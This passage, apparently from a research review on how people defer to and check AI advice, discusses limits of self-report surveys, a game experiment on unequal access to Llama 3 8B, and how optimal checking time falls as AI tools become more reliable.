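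Self-reports can show which checks people know about, consider worth mentioning and think are sufficient. They cannot show how often people check, because people forget some checks and may exaggerate others to seem diligent. Nor can they show how many errors got through, because people cannot report errors they missed. If trust is correlated with light checking, people may check less because they trust the tool, or they may trust it because they have never looked closely enough to find its mistakes.

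To measure deference at work, researchers would need to know which answers were wrong. They could take a random sample of the AI-written code that a group accepted, have independent programmers test it, and compare the errors with records of how long each author spent on the code. This would be expensive, but it would measure results instead of intentions.

### Unequal access to AI in games

In all of these studies, one person's payoff does not depend on how other people decide. The experiment closest to a strategic setting is by Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*. They analysed 484 people who played in pairs. In some pairs, one player could ask Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, for advice, and both players knew which of them had access to the model.

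Some pairs played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earned 20 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 and the cooperator earned nothing. Other pairs played a trust game. The first player could end the game with 10 points each or trust the second, who could then share 30 points equally or keep them all.

Shen and colleagues found no significant effect of AI access on cooperation in either game. But in the prisoner's dilemma, 28% of players with AI cooperated, compared with 48% of players in the same role when nobody had AI. With about 50 players in each group, the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from almost zero to nearly 40 percentage points, so they do not show that AI advice makes no difference to cooperation.

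AI access changed how players saw each other. In the trust game, 53% of second players expected cooperation from a first player who had AI, compared with 82% when neither had it. For second players who had the AI themselves, expectations were higher according to the paper's text but lower according to its chart. Players also rated the game as less fair when the second player, who could take everything, was the one with AI.

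Players followed the AI's advice 65.6% of the time. This is weak evidence of deference because there were only two options, so a player whose choices were unrelated to the advice would still match it about half the time. Shen and colleagues also required players to summarise the advice, which probably made them think about it more.

The experiment shows that an AI tool can affect people who do not use it by changing what they expect from those who do. The general feedback model allows for effects on others through *w*, the extra loss that automatic agents impose on planners. But in this experiment the AI user may have deliberated more than the other player, and each pair played only once. A test of the evolutionary question would need to show players how much AI users and others earned, and let them choose in later rounds whether to use AI.

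### Older AI systems and the value of checking

The results also depend on how reliable the AI was, which varied widely from study to study.

| Study | AI system | How often it was wrong | What the main result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos | Simulated, 2022 | Set by the experimenters | Deference as the effort of checking changes |
| Shaw and Nave | GPT-4o | About half the time | Deference mixed with quick human judgement |
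| Hussein Keke and colleagues | Scripted ChatGPT replies | Never | Quick human judgement and use of good advice |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Wrong final answers left out | Time, effort and expectations |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Mostly ChatGPT, mid-2025 | Unknown | Checks that people remember |
| Shen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | No single right answer | Choices and expectations in a game |

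By December 2026, much stronger systems had replaced these models. People have less reason to check a tool that makes fewer errors. In the earlier example, where each minute of checking halves the chance of missing an error, the best checking time is 4 minutes when the AI is wrong 16% of the time, 1 minute when it is wrong 2% of the time, and zero when it is wrong less than 1% of the time. The chance of a missed error is 1% in both of the first two cases. A better tool therefore saves sensible users time but doesn't reduce their missed errors until it is so reliable that they can stop checking.

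A decline in checking is therefore not, by itself, evidence of surrender. It would be a bad sign if missed errors became more common as tools improved. People might be cutting back on checking faster than the tools' reliability justified, or the remaining errors might have become harder to spot, so that each minute of checking achieved less. An employer could tell these apart by planting a few known errors of fixed difficulty in AI output each year and recording how many of them people catch.
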